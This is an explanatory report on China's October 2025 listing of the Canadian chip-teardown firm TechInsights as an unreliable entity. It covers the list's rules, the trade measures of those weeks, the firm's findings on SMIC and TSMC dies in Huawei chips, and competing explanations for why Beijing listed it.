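# China's Listing of the Chip-Teardown Firm TechInsights as an Unreliable Entity, October 2025

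## What China ordered on 9 October 2025, and against whom

TechInsights is a Canadian company that takes electronic devices apart and reports which chips they contain, who made the chips and how. On 9 October 2025 China's Ministry of Commerce put it and 13 other foreign entities on the Unreliable Entity List, the country's blacklist of foreign firms, organisations and people. The ministry barred all 14 from trading with China or making new investments there, and forbade anyone in China to deal with them. The case drew attention abroad because of Huawei, a Chinese electronics company that designs phone and AI chips. Huawei has been under American export controls since 2019, which forbid certain sales abroad or require a licence for them. Bloomberg Law's *China Blacklists Researcher That Exposed Huawei Chip Secrets* (2025) credits TechInsights with a key role since 2023 in exposing Huawei's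 chip secrets.

The firm is based in Ottawa, according to MLex's *China blacklists Canada's TechInsights after Huawei chip teardown reports* (2025), and its main business is semiconductor research. Chip makers, device makers and investors buy this research to learn what is inside products whose makers will not tell them. TechInsights also sells market research, partly through its subsidiary Strategy Analytics, and advice on trade rules. Its *Compliance Monitor Commentary* (2026), for example, analysed a Pentagon list of 188 Chinese military companies, a matter of some urgency for American defence contractors facing a new procurement ban.

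### The list and its rules

China announced the list in May 2019 but delayed it during trade negotiations with the United States (Conventus Law, 2020). The State Council, China's cabinet, approved the rules on 19 September 2020, and they took effect the same day. The *Provisions on the Unreliable Entity List* (2020), issued by the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM), have 14 articles and put a "working mechanism" in charge of the list. This is a committee of central government departments with its office at the ministry.

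Article 2 gives two grounds for action against a foreign entity. One is endangering China's sovereignty, security or development interests. The other is breaking off normal dealings with a Chinese company, or discriminating against it, in a way that violates normal market principles and seriously damages the company's rights. Under Article 7, the working mechanism weighs the danger to the country, the damage to Chinese companies and people, whether the conduct fits internationally accepted trade rules, and "other factors". It normally announces an investigation first, during which the foreign entity may defend itself. But Article 8 lets the mechanism list an entity without an investigation if it judges the facts to be clear.

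Under Article 10, the mechanism may restrict or ban an entity's China-related trade and its investment in China, keep its staff and vehicles out of the country, revoke work and residence permits, impose a fine, or take "other necessary measures". On paper, a Chinese company that really needs to trade with a banned entity can apply for permission under Article 12, and a listed entity can ask for removal under Article 13.

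China began to use the list in 2023 and used it far more often in 2025. It added ten American companies on 4 March 2025 in answer to US tariffs over the fentanyl trade, according to Geopolitechs' *China drops non-tariff retaliation to honor U.S. deal* (2025). It added seventeen more American entities on 4 and 9 April, according to Xinhua's *China adjusts unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2025), and three on 25 September, according to Akin Gump's *New Updates for 25-Sep-2025* (2025). By November, Morrison Foerster's *United States and China Reach Trade Agreement* put the total since 2023 at more than 70.

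### Announcement No. 10

The order of 9 October is Announcement No. 10 of 2025. CISTEC, a Japanese centre that advises exporters on security-related trade controls, published a full translation in *中国が米国の防衛関連企業やカナダの調査会社(日本子会社含む)等14社を信頼できないエンティティリストに追加* (2025). The working mechanism acted under the Foreign Trade Law, the National Security Law and the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, and cited Articles 2, 8 and 10 of the Provisions. The citation of Article 8 means that it acted directly, without a prior investigation. The order took effect on publication.

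It also set no deadline for the 14 to correct their conduct, although the Provisions allow for one. The mechanism must remove an entity that corrects its conduct within an announced deadline, but if no deadline was announced, removal is entirely at the mechanism's discretion.

The first of the three measures bars the listed entities from import and export activities related to China. The second bars them from new investment in China but does not affect what they already own there. Both are among the measures listed in Article 10, and both bind the foreign entity.

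The third measure bars people and organisations inside China from transactions, cooperation or other activities with the listed entities, "particularly the transmission of data and provision of sensitive information to them", in the English wording of Xinhua's *China adds 14 foreign entities to unreliable entity list* (2025). The ministry did not define "data" or "sensitive information" in the announcement. Because the ban applies to organisations inside China, on an ordinary reading it covers the Chinese offices of foreign companies as well as Chinese firms. The specific penalties in Article 10 do not include such a ban, so its legal basis is presumably the clause on other necessary measures.

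CISTEC notes that earlier listings had relied mainly on the bans on trade and investment, and infers that the ministry added the data ban with TechInsights in mind. That seems partly right, since a research firm may depend on data from Chinese contacts, which a maker of military drones has little use for. But TechInsights was not the only company on the list that deals in information.

Eleven of the 14 are defence businesses. Dedrone by Axon, DZYNE Technologies, Epirus and AeroVironment make drones or equipment for stopping them. The other seven are Elbit Systems of America, Exelis, Alliant Techsystems Operations, BAE Systems, Inc., Teledyne FLIR, VSE Corporation and Cubic Global Defense. The ministry listed BAE Systems, Inc., which is American, but not its British parent, the arms maker BAE Systems plc. *China Adds More Foreign Entities to Unreliable Entity List* (Tan, 2025) gave the name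 as just "BAE Systems", and some other reports named the parent in London.

The twelfth entity is Recorded Future, an American company that gathers intelligence on hackers and other threats, much of it from the open internet, and sells it to companies and governments. The thirteenth is the Halifax International Security Forum, which holds a conference in Canada each year for officials from governments and armed forces (Cash and Goh, 2025, *China adds 14 foreign entities, including tech consultancies, to ‘unreliable entity list’*).

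TechInsights Inc. is the last entry on the list and the only one with named subsidiaries, of which there are nine. Six have TechInsights in their names: the units in Japan, South Korea and the United States, two European companies (one of them Polish, judging by its legal form), and a market analysis company. The other three are named Strategy Analytics, and one of those is a German GmbH. A Chinese company therefore could not avoid the ban by dealing with the firm's office in Tokyo or Seoul, or by buying only its market research.

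Global Trade Alert's *China* entry for the listing, part of a public database of trade measures, has 22 entities instead of 14. It counts the 12 American companies, TechInsights and the nine subsidiaries separately, but leaves out the Halifax Forum because the database covers commercial entities.

### The weeks around the order

The listing came during a rapid exchange of trade restrictions. On 29 September the US Commerce Department published what is known as the affiliates rule. The department has its own blacklist, the US Entity List, which names foreign parties, including Huawei, to whom exporters may send controlled goods only with a licence. Until then, the restrictions did not apply to a listed company's legally separate subsidiaries unless the department had named them too. The new rule extended the restrictions to any company in which listed parties together held at least half the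 shares. A weekly bulletin from a Shenzhen trade office, 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2025), gives an example: if one listed company owns 35% of a firm and another owns 15%, the rule covers the firm.

The same bulletin covers the next two American moves. On 7 October a House of Representatives committee reported that China had spent $38 billion in 2024 with the five leading American, Japanese and Dutch makers of chip-making tools, 39% of their combined revenue, and called for tighter controls. On 8 October the Commerce Department added 29 entries to its Entity List, 19 of them in China. It accused the Chinese companies of helping to get American components into the drones of Iran and its allied militias.

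China's announcements of 9 October went well beyond the 14 listings. The ministry, in part jointly with the customs administration, issued six sets of export controls that day, four of them on rare earths, a group of metals of which China refines most of the world's supply. Announcement No. 56 covered processing equipment and raw materials, No. 57 further rare-earth metals such as holmium and ytterbium, and No. 62 the technology for producing rare earths and magnets. No. 61 was the most ambitious. As Pillsbury (2025), an American law firm, describes it, a company outside China would have needed a Chinese licence to ship certain goods from one foreign country to another if controlled Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. China had never before tried to apply its export control law abroad in this way. (Nos. 55 and 58 dealt with synthetic diamond and battery materials.)

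The rare-earth controls were serious for the chip industry because its suppliers need magnets and semiconductor materials made with rare earths. Morrison Foerster adds that the controls included restrictions aimed particularly at military, semiconductor and AI uses. China would in principle refuse applications for rare earths from foreign military users and from companies on a separate export-control list, and CISTEC thought it might treat companies on the Unreliable Entity List the same way.

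On 10 October President Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff on Chinese goods from 1 November, along with export controls on critical software. The S&P 500 index fell 2.7% that day.

### What the truce changed

Negotiators met in Kuala Lumpur later in October, and Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to a truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. The two governments issued separate accounts of the truce instead of a joint text. China then did less on the Unreliable Entity List than the United States had said it would.

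According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), China would suspend or remove "all of the retaliatory non-tariff countermeasures" it had taken against the United States since 4 March 2025, including the listing of "certain American companies" as unreliable entities. By date alone, this would include the 9 October listings. The Chinese ministry's notices of 5 November were narrower. Xinhua's *China adjusts unreliable entity list measures for some US firms* (2025) reported that, from 10 November, the ministry would lift the March listings and keep the April ones suspended for a year. It mentioned neither the three companies listed in September nor the 14 entities listed in October.

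Whether this broke the promise depends on how one reads the promise. Geopolitechs thought the notices showed China keeping its word, and pointed out that the relief matched American steps on tariffs. China ended the March measures because Washington had ended a fentanyl tariff, and kept the April measures on hold because Washington had done the same with its "reciprocal" tariffs. The October listing did not correspond to any tariff. China could also argue that the listing was never retaliation, since the ministry had justified it on national security grounds. That argument would cover the 12 American companies. TechInsights had an even weaker claim to relief, because the White House text referred to American companies and the firm is Canadian.

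By contrast, the two governments suspended or partly withdrew the other measures of those weeks. On 7 November, China suspended all six October export-control announcements until 10 November 2026 through MOFCOM's *商务部、海关总署公告2025年第70号* (2025). The United States suspended the affiliates rule for a year and withdrew some of its 8 October listings. The Commerce Department removed the Chinese and Hong Kong units of Arrow Electronics, an American component distributor, according to Akin Gump's *New Updates for 13-Nov-2025* (2025).

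When the truce's first year ended in November 2026, the two sides extended it by two months. China extended its pause on the rare-earth controls to 10 January 2027, as Reuters reported in AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Washington did the same for the affiliates rule, according to Ma (2026), in *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*. The ministry's notice of 9 November, carried in Xinhua's *商务部新闻发言人就调整不可靠实体清单措施答记者问* (2026), extended the suspension of only one Unreliable Entity List order, Announcement No. 7 of 4 April 2025, and again gave TechInsights no relief. The table shows what happened to each round of listings since the White House's starting date.

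| Date of listing | Entities | What followed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March 2025 | 10 American | Measures ended on 10 November 2025 | Geopolitechs |
| 4 April 2025 | 11 American | Suspension extended to January 2027 | Xinhua |
| 9 April 2025 | 6 American | Measures ended in August 2025 | Xinhua |
| 25 September 2025 | 3 American | No relief in the notices of November 2025 | Xinhua |
| 9 October 2025 | 14, including TechInsights | Still in force in December 2026 | Global Trade Alert |

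The evidence for the last row is fairly good. In December 2026, Global Trade Alert listed the October measures as in force, with no revocation date. The database depends on public announcements, but the Provisions require the working mechanism to announce any removal, so an unannounced removal is unlikely. However, the Provisions do not require the ministry to publish the individual exemptions it grants under Article 12, so a Chinese company may have permission to deal with TechInsights without outsiders knowing.

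Canada's government seems to have made no public statement about the listing of TechInsights, though it may have raised the matter with Beijing in private. By contrast, when China sanctioned two Canadian human rights groups and 20 campaigners on 22 December 2024, Global Affairs Canada's *Statement on the imposition of arbitrary sanctions against Canadian individuals and entities* (2024) condemned the decision two days later.

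## What TechInsights had found inside Huawei's chips

By October 2025 TechInsights had spent more than three years publishing evidence on how well China could make advanced chips. It gathered this evidence through teardowns, in which devices and chips are taken apart. Three teardowns were of chips made by SMIC, China's leading foundry (a company that manufactures chips designed by others). These chips, one from a Bitcoin miner and two from Huawei phones, showed progress that American export controls aimed to prevent. In two more teardowns, of Huawei's AI accelerators (chips for training and running AI models), TechInsights found parts from Taiwan and South Korea.

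### How a teardown identifies a chip's maker

Anyone can buy a Huawei phone to take apart, but the company's accelerators are harder to obtain because they go to data centres. In August 2025, TechInsights (2025) announced that it had received an Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading accelerator, but it did not name the supplier.

The engineers X-ray the package, the casing that protects a chip and connects it to the circuit board, to see how many dies are inside. A die is a piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits, and an accelerator's package holds several, sometimes from different manufacturers. The engineers then open the package, usually with acid or heat, and photograph each die. Designers often leave a logo or part number on the silicon. These markings help identify the designer but are seldom enough to determine which foundry made the die.

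For that, the engineers have to look at the transistors. One TechInsights report on an SMIC chip, *MinerVa Semiconductor MINERVA7 Bitcoin ASIC SMIC N+1 7 nm FinFET*, for example, contains a photograph of the die at the level of the transistor gates, below the wiring, and electron microscope images of cuts through the chip. Some cuts go straight down, and others slope, which spreads out the thin layers and makes them easier to tell apart. The report also has chemical analyses of the materials.

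The engineers use the images to measure pitches, the distances at which structures repeat. Jones (2022), in *Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean*, names three key pitches. Fin pitch is the distance between the thin ridges of silicon that form the transistors. Contacted poly pitch is the distance from one transistor gate to the next, and metal 2 pitch is the spacing of wires in the second wiring layer. The engineers compare the pitches, shapes and materials with those of chips whose origin they know.

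The same comparison identifies the process node, or generation of chip manufacturing. Foundries name nodes in nanometres (7nm, 5nm), but the names don't refer to a measured length, so two analysts with the same measurements can agree on the foundry and disagree about the node.

After its first SMIC finding, TechInsights answered common questions in *SMIC’s Next Generation Process*, a post by Abt. Abt wrote that the analysis reveals a chip's structures, materials and dimensions, but that there is no way to identify the machines that made it. Abt also expected SMIC's production capability to be "very limited", but inferred this from the difficulty of making such chips without the newest machines, since nothing in the chip itself would show it. A working die proves that the foundry can make one, but does not show how many others it made, what share of them worked (the yield), or what they cost.

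### SMIC's 7nm chips, 2022 to 2024

TechInsights' first finding, in July 2022, came from a Bitcoin mining machine rather than a Huawei device. TechPowerUp's *Chinese SMIC Ships 7 nm Chips, Reportedly Copied TSMC's Design* (2022) reported that TechInsights had examined a chip from the machine, sold under the name MinerVa, and concluded that SMIC had made it with 7nm technology. The last SMIC node TechInsights had seen was 14nm. Sanctions kept SMIC from buying the most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light to print circuits on silicon. Abt explained that a foundry can still make 7nm features with older deep ultraviolet machines, which are far easier to get, though the process is much more complex.

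The chip's 7nm label was debatable. Jones pointed out that its fin pitch was larger than that of the 10nm process at Taiwan's TSMC, the world's largest foundry, and that its other two pitches were the same. But TechInsights found many similarities when it compared the chip's process with TSMC's 7nm process. The firm had at first said only, in *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner*, that the chip "may be leading to a true 7nm process" with smaller logic and memory cells. A Bitcoin miner repeats one simple calculation and needs little memory, so it was a weak test of such a process.

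TechInsights was less careful with the headline of its follow-up, *Comparison confirms that SMIC reaches 7nm without access to western equipment*. According to Abt, the firm's analysis could not have confirmed this, and the text below the headline claims only that sanctions restricted SMIC's access to the most advanced equipment. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm quoted by TechPowerUp, has since written that Chinese production of Huawei's accelerators depends on tens of billions of dollars' worth of American, Dutch and Japanese machines. The similarities to TSMC's process also led to reports that SMIC had copied it. SMIC may have done so, but a teardown can show only that the processes are similar, not why.

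People in the industry were less surprised than the press. Clarke argued in *Misplaced outrage over near-7nm SMIC chip* that informed observers had expected the chip because they had long known that designers were sending SMIC finished designs for the process.

The next finding caused far more alarm. In 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a new processor, the Kirin 9000S. (Kirin is Huawei's family of phone chips and Ascend its family of accelerators.) Huawei has not officially disclosed who made the processor, according to Silicon UK's *TSMC Stops Supplying Customer, After Discovery Of Restricted Chip*. TechInsights took the phone apart that September and concluded that SMIC had made the chip on N+2, its second-generation 7nm-class process. This was stronger evidence than the Bitcoin miner, because a phone processor combines many kinds of circuit and must be made in the millions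 for a popular phone. The chip "spooked lawmakers in Washington" (Lim 2024, *Huawei reportedly keeps getting advanced chips*), because the export controls should have made it extremely difficult to produce. Many analysts thought it might be a one-off that SMIC could not make at scale.

The Kirin 9010 was evidence against that view. Huawei used the chip in the Pura 70, a phone it began selling on 18 April 2024, and TechInsights took one apart within about a week. TechInsights had "high confidence" that SMIC had again used its N+2 process. SMIC had therefore not moved to a newer process, but Huawei had a second generation of phones with advanced Chinese-made processors.

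Sales figures gave better evidence of volume. Lim reports that Huawei sold 1.6 million Mate 60 Pros in the first six weeks, and that its total phone shipments in the first quarter of 2024 were 70% higher than a year earlier. Even these figures do not show SMIC's yield, because Huawei may have accepted higher costs. The Biden administration began pressing the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea to enforce controls more strictly, and in particular to stop servicing chipmaking machines in Chinese factories.

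### The TSMC die in the Ascend 910B

In October 2024 TechInsights found that TSMC had made an Ascend 910B, an accelerator that Huawei released in 2022. It had taken apart at least one of Huawei's accelerators, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024), which relied on unnamed people because TechInsights' report was not yet public. Outsiders had assumed that SMIC also made the 910B. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* attributed it to SMIC and covered photographs of its die, which had fewer processing cores than the original Ascend 910's.

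A TSMC die in a Huawei product does not by itself prove a violation, because TSMC lawfully made the original Ascend 910 in 2019. In 2020 the United States extended its controls to chips that foreign companies make for Huawei with American technology, and TSMC says it has supplied nothing to Huawei since mid-September of that year. But the 910B came out two years after that cut-off and has a different die, so leftover stock of the original 910 could not explain what TechInsights had found.

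Freifeld (2024) reported in *Exclusive-TSMC told US of chip in Huawei product after TechInsights finding*, a Reuters story of 22 October, that TechInsights told TSMC about the die before publishing its report, and that TSMC notified the US Commerce Department about two weeks before the Reuters story ran. One unnamed source gave this account, and another confirmed the teardown.

TSMC has since disclosed most of this publicly. Its 2024 annual report said it had told the American and Taiwanese authorities in October 2024 that a customer's chip might have ended up with a "restricted entity". The report did not name Huawei or TechInsights. In October 2025, TSMC told Bloomberg that TechInsights had analysed the die a year earlier, and that it had halted production and shipments of the chip since then. Only the account of TechInsights' message to TSMC still depends on an unnamed source.

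It is less certain that the teardown started the American investigation. On 18 October 2024, four days before the finding became public, *TSMC says it will take 'prompt action to ensure compliance'* (Lim, 2024) covered a reported US probe into TSMC's possible work for Huawei. According to SiliconANGLE's *TSMC notifies US of potential attempt to make Huawei chip* (2024), the department was looking into both AI and smartphone chips. TSMC's own warning about ten days earlier may have prompted the probe, but the mention of smartphone chips suggests that the department had other leads too. The department would not confirm that it was investigating.

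### Sophgo and the American response

TechInsights could identify the foundry but not the buyer. TSMC could identify the buyer because it knows which customer ordered which design. Taiwan's economy ministry told AFP that the customer had been a client since before the 2020 controls and had received no shipments since 11 October (Fortune, 2024). *TSMC suspended shipments to China firm after chip found on Huawei processor*, a Reuters story carried by Prothom Alo, soon named the customer as Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer affiliated with Bitmain, which makes cryptocurrency mining machines. Sophgo had ordered chips that matched the one in the 910B.

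Sophgo replied that it had never had any business relationship with Huawei and had given TSMC a detailed report to prove it. Huawei said it had not produced any chips through TSMC since the 2020 rules. TSMC repeated that it had not supplied Huawei since September 2020. Huawei's and TSMC's statements could both be literally true if an intermediary placed the orders, but if that intermediary was Sophgo, its denial was false.

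American officials and politicians have since treated it as one. The House Select Committee on China (2026) published a letter in which its chairman, John Moolenaar, calls Sophgo a Huawei front company that obtained millions of dies in 2023 and 2024. Still, the public evidence consists of the matching design and the government's actions. Reuters could not determine how the chip got from Sophgo's order into Huawei's product, and no public document seems to explain it.

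In November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping chips of 7nm or below to customers in China who could use them for AI. In January 2025 the department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, put Sophgo on the US Entity List (*Additions to the Entity List*, 2025). *US blacklists company that ordered TSMC chip found in Huawei processor* (Freifeld, 2025) connected the listing directly to the die in the 910B.

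The Bureau of Industry and Security also issued a general rule for foundries, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which requires them to presume that any advanced chip they export needs a licence unless they have carried out certain checks. A letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren on the Senate Banking Committee's website (2026) describes the rule as a response to the Huawei case. The case TechInsights had uncovered was the main example of the problem, though the firm cannot be given sole credit for such a broad rule.

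In April 2025, *TSMC could face US$1 billion or more fine from US probe* (Freifeld, 2025) reported, citing two unnamed sources, that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more to settle the investigation. TSMC's factories in Taiwan fall under American export controls because their equipment contains American technology, and the regulations allow a fine of up to twice the value of the illegal transactions. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the think tank RAND, estimated that TSMC had made nearly three million chips of the design, most of which probably went to Huawei. A $1 billion fine would imply sales of at least $500 million, or roughly $170 a chip on Heim's count. Heim also argued that TSMC should have refused the order, since the design was plainly for AI and the customer had its headquarters in China. TSMC said it was committed to complying with the law and was cooperating with the department.

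No such fine had become public by the spring of 2026. In February, according to Supply Chain Dive, the bureau's largest penalty was still the $300 million that the disk drive maker Seagate paid in 2023, also over sales to Huawei. In its annual report for 2025, published that spring, TSMC listed a patent dispute as its only material legal proceeding but said it was still answering the authorities' requests for information about the diverted chip.

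Warren argued in July 2026 that the foundry rule had lost its force, because it depended on a worldwide licence requirement that the Trump administration had stopped enforcing in May 2025. Moolenaar thought the rule still applied and asked the bureau to say so. New American rules that took effect on 19 November 2026 bar TSMC from clearing Chinese customers' advanced designs through its own technical checks. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) reported that TSMC had halted the affected orders at 16nm and below unless the customers obtained licences. One source said that some Chinese AI chip designers still had access to TSMC's 7nm process until that day.

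### The Ascend 910C

TechInsights finished its first analyses of the Ascend 910C in August 2025 and released them to some of its subscribers. Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) made the main findings public on 3 October, six days before China listed the firm. TechInsights had examined multiple samples and concluded that TSMC had made the dies. It also found HBM2E, an older type of high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked memory placed beside an accelerator to feed it data quickly. The memory came from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix, whose parts were in two different samples.

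Huawei makes the 910C by packaging two 910B dies together. TSMC told Bloomberg that the dies in the teardown appeared to be the same dies TechInsights had analysed a year earlier, not newer ones. The teardown's new findings were that Huawei's best accelerator still contained these dies a year after TSMC had stopped production, and that its memory was also foreign.

SK Hynix said it had ended all transactions with Huawei after the 2020 restrictions. Samsung said it complied with American export rules and had no business with the companies they restrict. Huawei did not respond during a week-long Chinese holiday. When and how it got the memory does not seem to be publicly known. The United States did not restrict sales of HBM2 and newer types to China as a whole until late 2024, and SemiAnalysis believed Huawei had stockpiled the memory.

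Both sides of the argument over export controls could use TechInsights' work. The phone chips suggested that the controls had failed to stop SMIC from reaching 7nm. Huawei's accelerators still relied on Taiwanese dies and Korean memory six years after the company went on the Entity List, which suggested that the controls were still hurting it. But the TSMC dies were also evidence of weak enforcement, because Huawei had obtained millions of chips that the controls should have kept from it.

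The two sets of findings are compatible. SemiAnalysis wrote that SMIC had a 7nm process but that TSMC had made the vast majority of the dies in the 910B and 910C. One possible reason is that a large accelerator die is more likely than a small phone die to contain a defect, so a process that is good enough for phones may produce few working accelerators. Another is that Huawei had no reason to leave a stockpile of TSMC dies unused, however good SMIC had become. A teardown does not measure yield, so it cannot show which explanation is right. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei had enough TSMC dies for the 910C through the end of 2025, and expected a shortage of high-bandwidth memory to limit Chinese production by about the same time.

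## Why TechInsights was listed: the official reasons and the other explanations

China's only official reasons for listing TechInsights are in a short statement that a Ministry of Commerce spokesperson issued the same day. According to the ministry, the listed foreign entities had engaged in "so-called military-technical cooperation" with Taiwan, made "egregious statements concerning China" and helped foreign governments suppress Chinese enterprises. The spokesperson named only two of the 14 entities, TechInsights and the counter-drone company Dedrone. China did not mention Huawei, SMIC or teardowns when it listed TechInsights.

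### Which charge was meant for TechInsights

In the ministry's English version, all 14 entities appear to face all three charges. The Chinese original, as quoted by Fan Wei (2025) in *这些外国实体为何被列入不可靠实体清单*, an article in the Communist Party newspaper Global Times, also includes the word 分别, meaning "respectively" or "separately". The ministry was therefore dividing the charges among the 14, but it did not say which entity had done what. It had also skipped the investigation stage, so it published no findings that might show this.

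In its previous round of listings, on 25 September, MOFCOM accused the three American companies it listed only of military-technical cooperation with Taiwan. It added the other two charges in October, most likely to cover TechInsights and the two other entities that do not make or service military equipment.

The Taiwan charge fits TechInsights poorly. The firm has no publicly known work for Taiwan's armed forces. It warned TSMC about the die in the Ascend 910B, but TSMC is a commercial chip maker. It also writes market commentary on Taiwanese policy for its customers. *Taiwan's Export Controls on Huawei and SMIC*, for instance, forecasts that the controls could severely limit Huawei's access to Taiwanese packaging technology and might speed up China's development of its own tools and materials.

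As for egregious statements, Fan's article claims that TechInsights repeatedly used "so-called reports" to smear Chinese technology companies as plagiarists of Taiwanese ones. Fan does not identify the reports or the companies. The most likely candidate is the 2022 comparison of SMIC's 7nm process with TSMC's, which led to press stories that SMIC had copied TSMC. If so, the complaint concerned a three-year-old analysis of a Bitcoin mining chip and left out everything the firm had found in Huawei's accelerators. A Chinese newspaper may have had good reason to omit those findings, since complaining about the Ascend 910C report would have told readers what it contained. The accusation is also one-sided, because TechInsights' best-known finding, the SMIC-made processor in the Mate 60 Pro, was evidence of Chinese progress.

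The charge that fits best is that TechInsights helped foreign governments suppress Chinese companies. Its 910B teardown led to the American action against Sophgo. On the public record this help was indirect, because TechInsights took its finding to TSMC, but the ministry's wording doesn't require direct contact with a government or intent. TechInsights also sells research to companies that have to comply with American restrictions. Its *Compliance Monitor Commentary* of June 2026 covers the Pentagon's designation of SMIC and the memory makers YMTC and CXMT. It was published too late to be a reason for the listing, but a Chinese official could easily describe such a service as helping Washington.

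### A batch aimed mostly at Taiwan's drones

The Chinese experts Fan interviewed saw the order mainly as a move against Taiwan's drone programme. Zheng Jian, a professor at Xiamen University's Taiwan Research Institute, said the ministry was responding to foreign companies that help Taiwan build drones and anti-drone defences. Chen Guiqing, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argued that the listed companies would lose access to mainland parts. This would handicap them, since Chinese companies hold more than 70% of the world market for small and light drones, according to a Chinese industry association.

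This reading is well supported for the drone companies. Dedrone, DZYNE, Epirus and AeroVironment all joined a US Commerce Department trade delegation to Taiwan in September 2024. AeroVironment had US approval to sell Taiwan more than $60 million worth of Switchblade attack drones, and in September 2025 it signed a memorandum with Taiwan's main military research institute. China had already sanctioned AeroVironment, BAE Systems, Inc. and Alliant Techsystems Operations in 2024 for supplying arms to Taiwan.

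It explains the listing of TechInsights much less well. Fan accuses the firm in only one sentence, near the end. Zheng then says China will act against any foreign institution that helps "Taiwan independence" forces make trouble, a description that fits a chip-analysis company poorly. Han Kun's *中国出口管制的常态化演进* (2026), a review by a Chinese law firm, describes the January 2025 listings as focused on the defence industry, but the October one as covering both defence-related fields and key technologies. So the order as a whole probably had more than one purpose, though the ministry may still have had a single reason for including TechInsights.

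### Punishment for exposing Huawei

Most Western coverage, including Bloomberg Law's, connected the listing with the teardowns. MLex noted that the listing followed the Ascend 910C report and took it as a sign that Beijing was determined to protect its chipmakers. Tom's Hardware's *China bans research company that helped unearth Huawei's use of TSMC tech* makes the argument most clearly. It is easy to see why the defence companies were listed, but TechInsights is not a defence company, so its work on Huawei is the most likely reason. That work had shown that Huawei was relying on foreign chips while Beijing was promoting self-sufficiency.

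The timing is weaker evidence for this than it seems. The ministry acted six days after Bloomberg made the 910C findings public, but those days fell almost entirely within China's National Day holiday, and 9 October was the first working day after it. The ministry must also have drafted that day's export controls earlier. Officials are unlikely to have spent the holiday preparing an order against 14 entities, with a list of one firm's subsidiaries, in response to a news story.

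But they could have known about the findings well before October, because TechInsights had released its first 910C analyses to subscribers in August. Its reports attract Chinese technology companies among others, according to Chen Jia, an independent analyst quoted in World Trade Scanner's *Beijing Blacklists Canadian Chip Consultancy Behind Huawei Teardowns as Tech War Escalates* (2025), which reproduces a South China Morning Post report. In June, TechInsights had reported that the Kirin X90, the chip in a new Huawei laptop, was still a 7nm product, a sign that Huawei and SMIC were struggling to reach 5nm. The listing makes more sense as a response to several such reports than to the headlines of 3 October.

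The spokesperson's choice of names is also modest evidence. Dedrone is the first entry in the order, so naming it was routine. TechInsights is the last, and the ministry could have left it unnamed, as it did the 12 others. Officials may have used the first and last entries as shorthand for the whole list. If they singled out TechInsights on purpose, they wanted people to notice its listing, but this does not establish why they listed it.

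### What the data ban suggests

CISTEC's inference that the ministry added the data ban with TechInsights in mind depends on a contrast with earlier orders, whose terms are public. JETRO's *信頼できないエンティティー・リスト* (2025), a guide from Japan's trade promotion agency, gives the terms of most listings up to January 2025. The Shenzhen trade office's bulletin of 10 November 2025 gives the terms of the March and 4 April listings, and CGTN's *China's commerce ministry adds 3 U.S. firms to unreliable entity list* (2025) gives the terms of the September listings.

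| Date of listing | Entities | Measures besides the bans on trade and new investment | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Lockheed Martin and a Raytheon unit | Ban on executives entering or working in China; fines of twice the value of arms sales to Taiwan | JETRO |
| January 2025 | 21 American defence companies | Ban on executives entering or working in China | JETRO |
| 4 March 2025 | 10 American companies | None | Shenzhen trade office |
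| 4 April 2025 | 11 American companies | None | Shenzhen trade office |
| 25 September 2025 | 3 American companies | None | CGTN |
| 9 October 2025 | 14 entities, including TechInsights | Ban on dealings by people and organisations in China, especially sending data | CISTEC |

CISTEC was right that the data ban was new, although many earlier orders had gone beyond trade and investment by barring executives from entering China. The nearest precedent on the Unreliable Entity List was a May 2024 notice about Caplugs, an American company that China accused of passing Chinese goods to listed arms makers. Chinese firms could still sell to Caplugs, but had to take steps to stop it from passing the goods on.

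But the ministry had used such a ban before it listed TechInsights. On 13 August 2025 it sanctioned two European banks under the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law and barred people and organisations in China from "transactions, cooperation and other activities" with them, as quoted by Han Kun. It used the same wording on 14 October against five American subsidiaries of the South Korean shipbuilder Hanwha Ocean. The TechInsights order of 9 October cites the same law and is almost identical, but adds the words about data and sensitive information. Only those added words can therefore support CISTEC's inference.

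The added words fit Recorded Future, the threat-intelligence company, as well as they fit TechInsights. The ministry had not always added such words when it listed companies that deal in information. TextOre and Exovera, two American companies that analyse openly available material, were among the ten it listed in March, and it barred them only from trade and new investment. The change by October may have been due to TechInsights, to Recorded Future, or to a general hardening of policy as relations with Washington worsened.

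Whichever company the ministry had in mind, the clause singles out data, which suggests that the ministry wanted to stop information from leaving China as well as punish TechInsights. It could have banned trade with the firm if it had only wanted to hurt it commercially. Chen Jia thought the listing would alarm consultancies and product reviewers in China, who might now see legal risks in their own work. The ministry may have intended that effect too.

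### Leverage and retaliation

Other explanations start from the dispute between Beijing and Washington. Ji and Ma's *China sanctions US defence firms, chip data provider in latest curbs* quotes Xu Tianchen, senior China economist at the Economist Intelligence Unit, as saying that Beijing's move could be seen as a way to gain leverage before the expected meeting between Trump and Xi. This explanation is appealing because the rare-earth controls China announced the same day worked as leverage. Washington entered negotiations, and China then suspended the controls.

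TechInsights would have been a poor bargaining chip, though, because it is Canadian and Washington had less reason to make concessions for it. China also kept the listing in force during negotiations. Han Kun's table of the 2025 listings records relief for the companies listed in March and April but none for the October group, whose listings were still in force in December 2026. China may be saving them for a later round of talks, but this becomes less plausible the longer it waits. Xu's explanation accounts better for the date of the announcement than for the choice of TechInsights.

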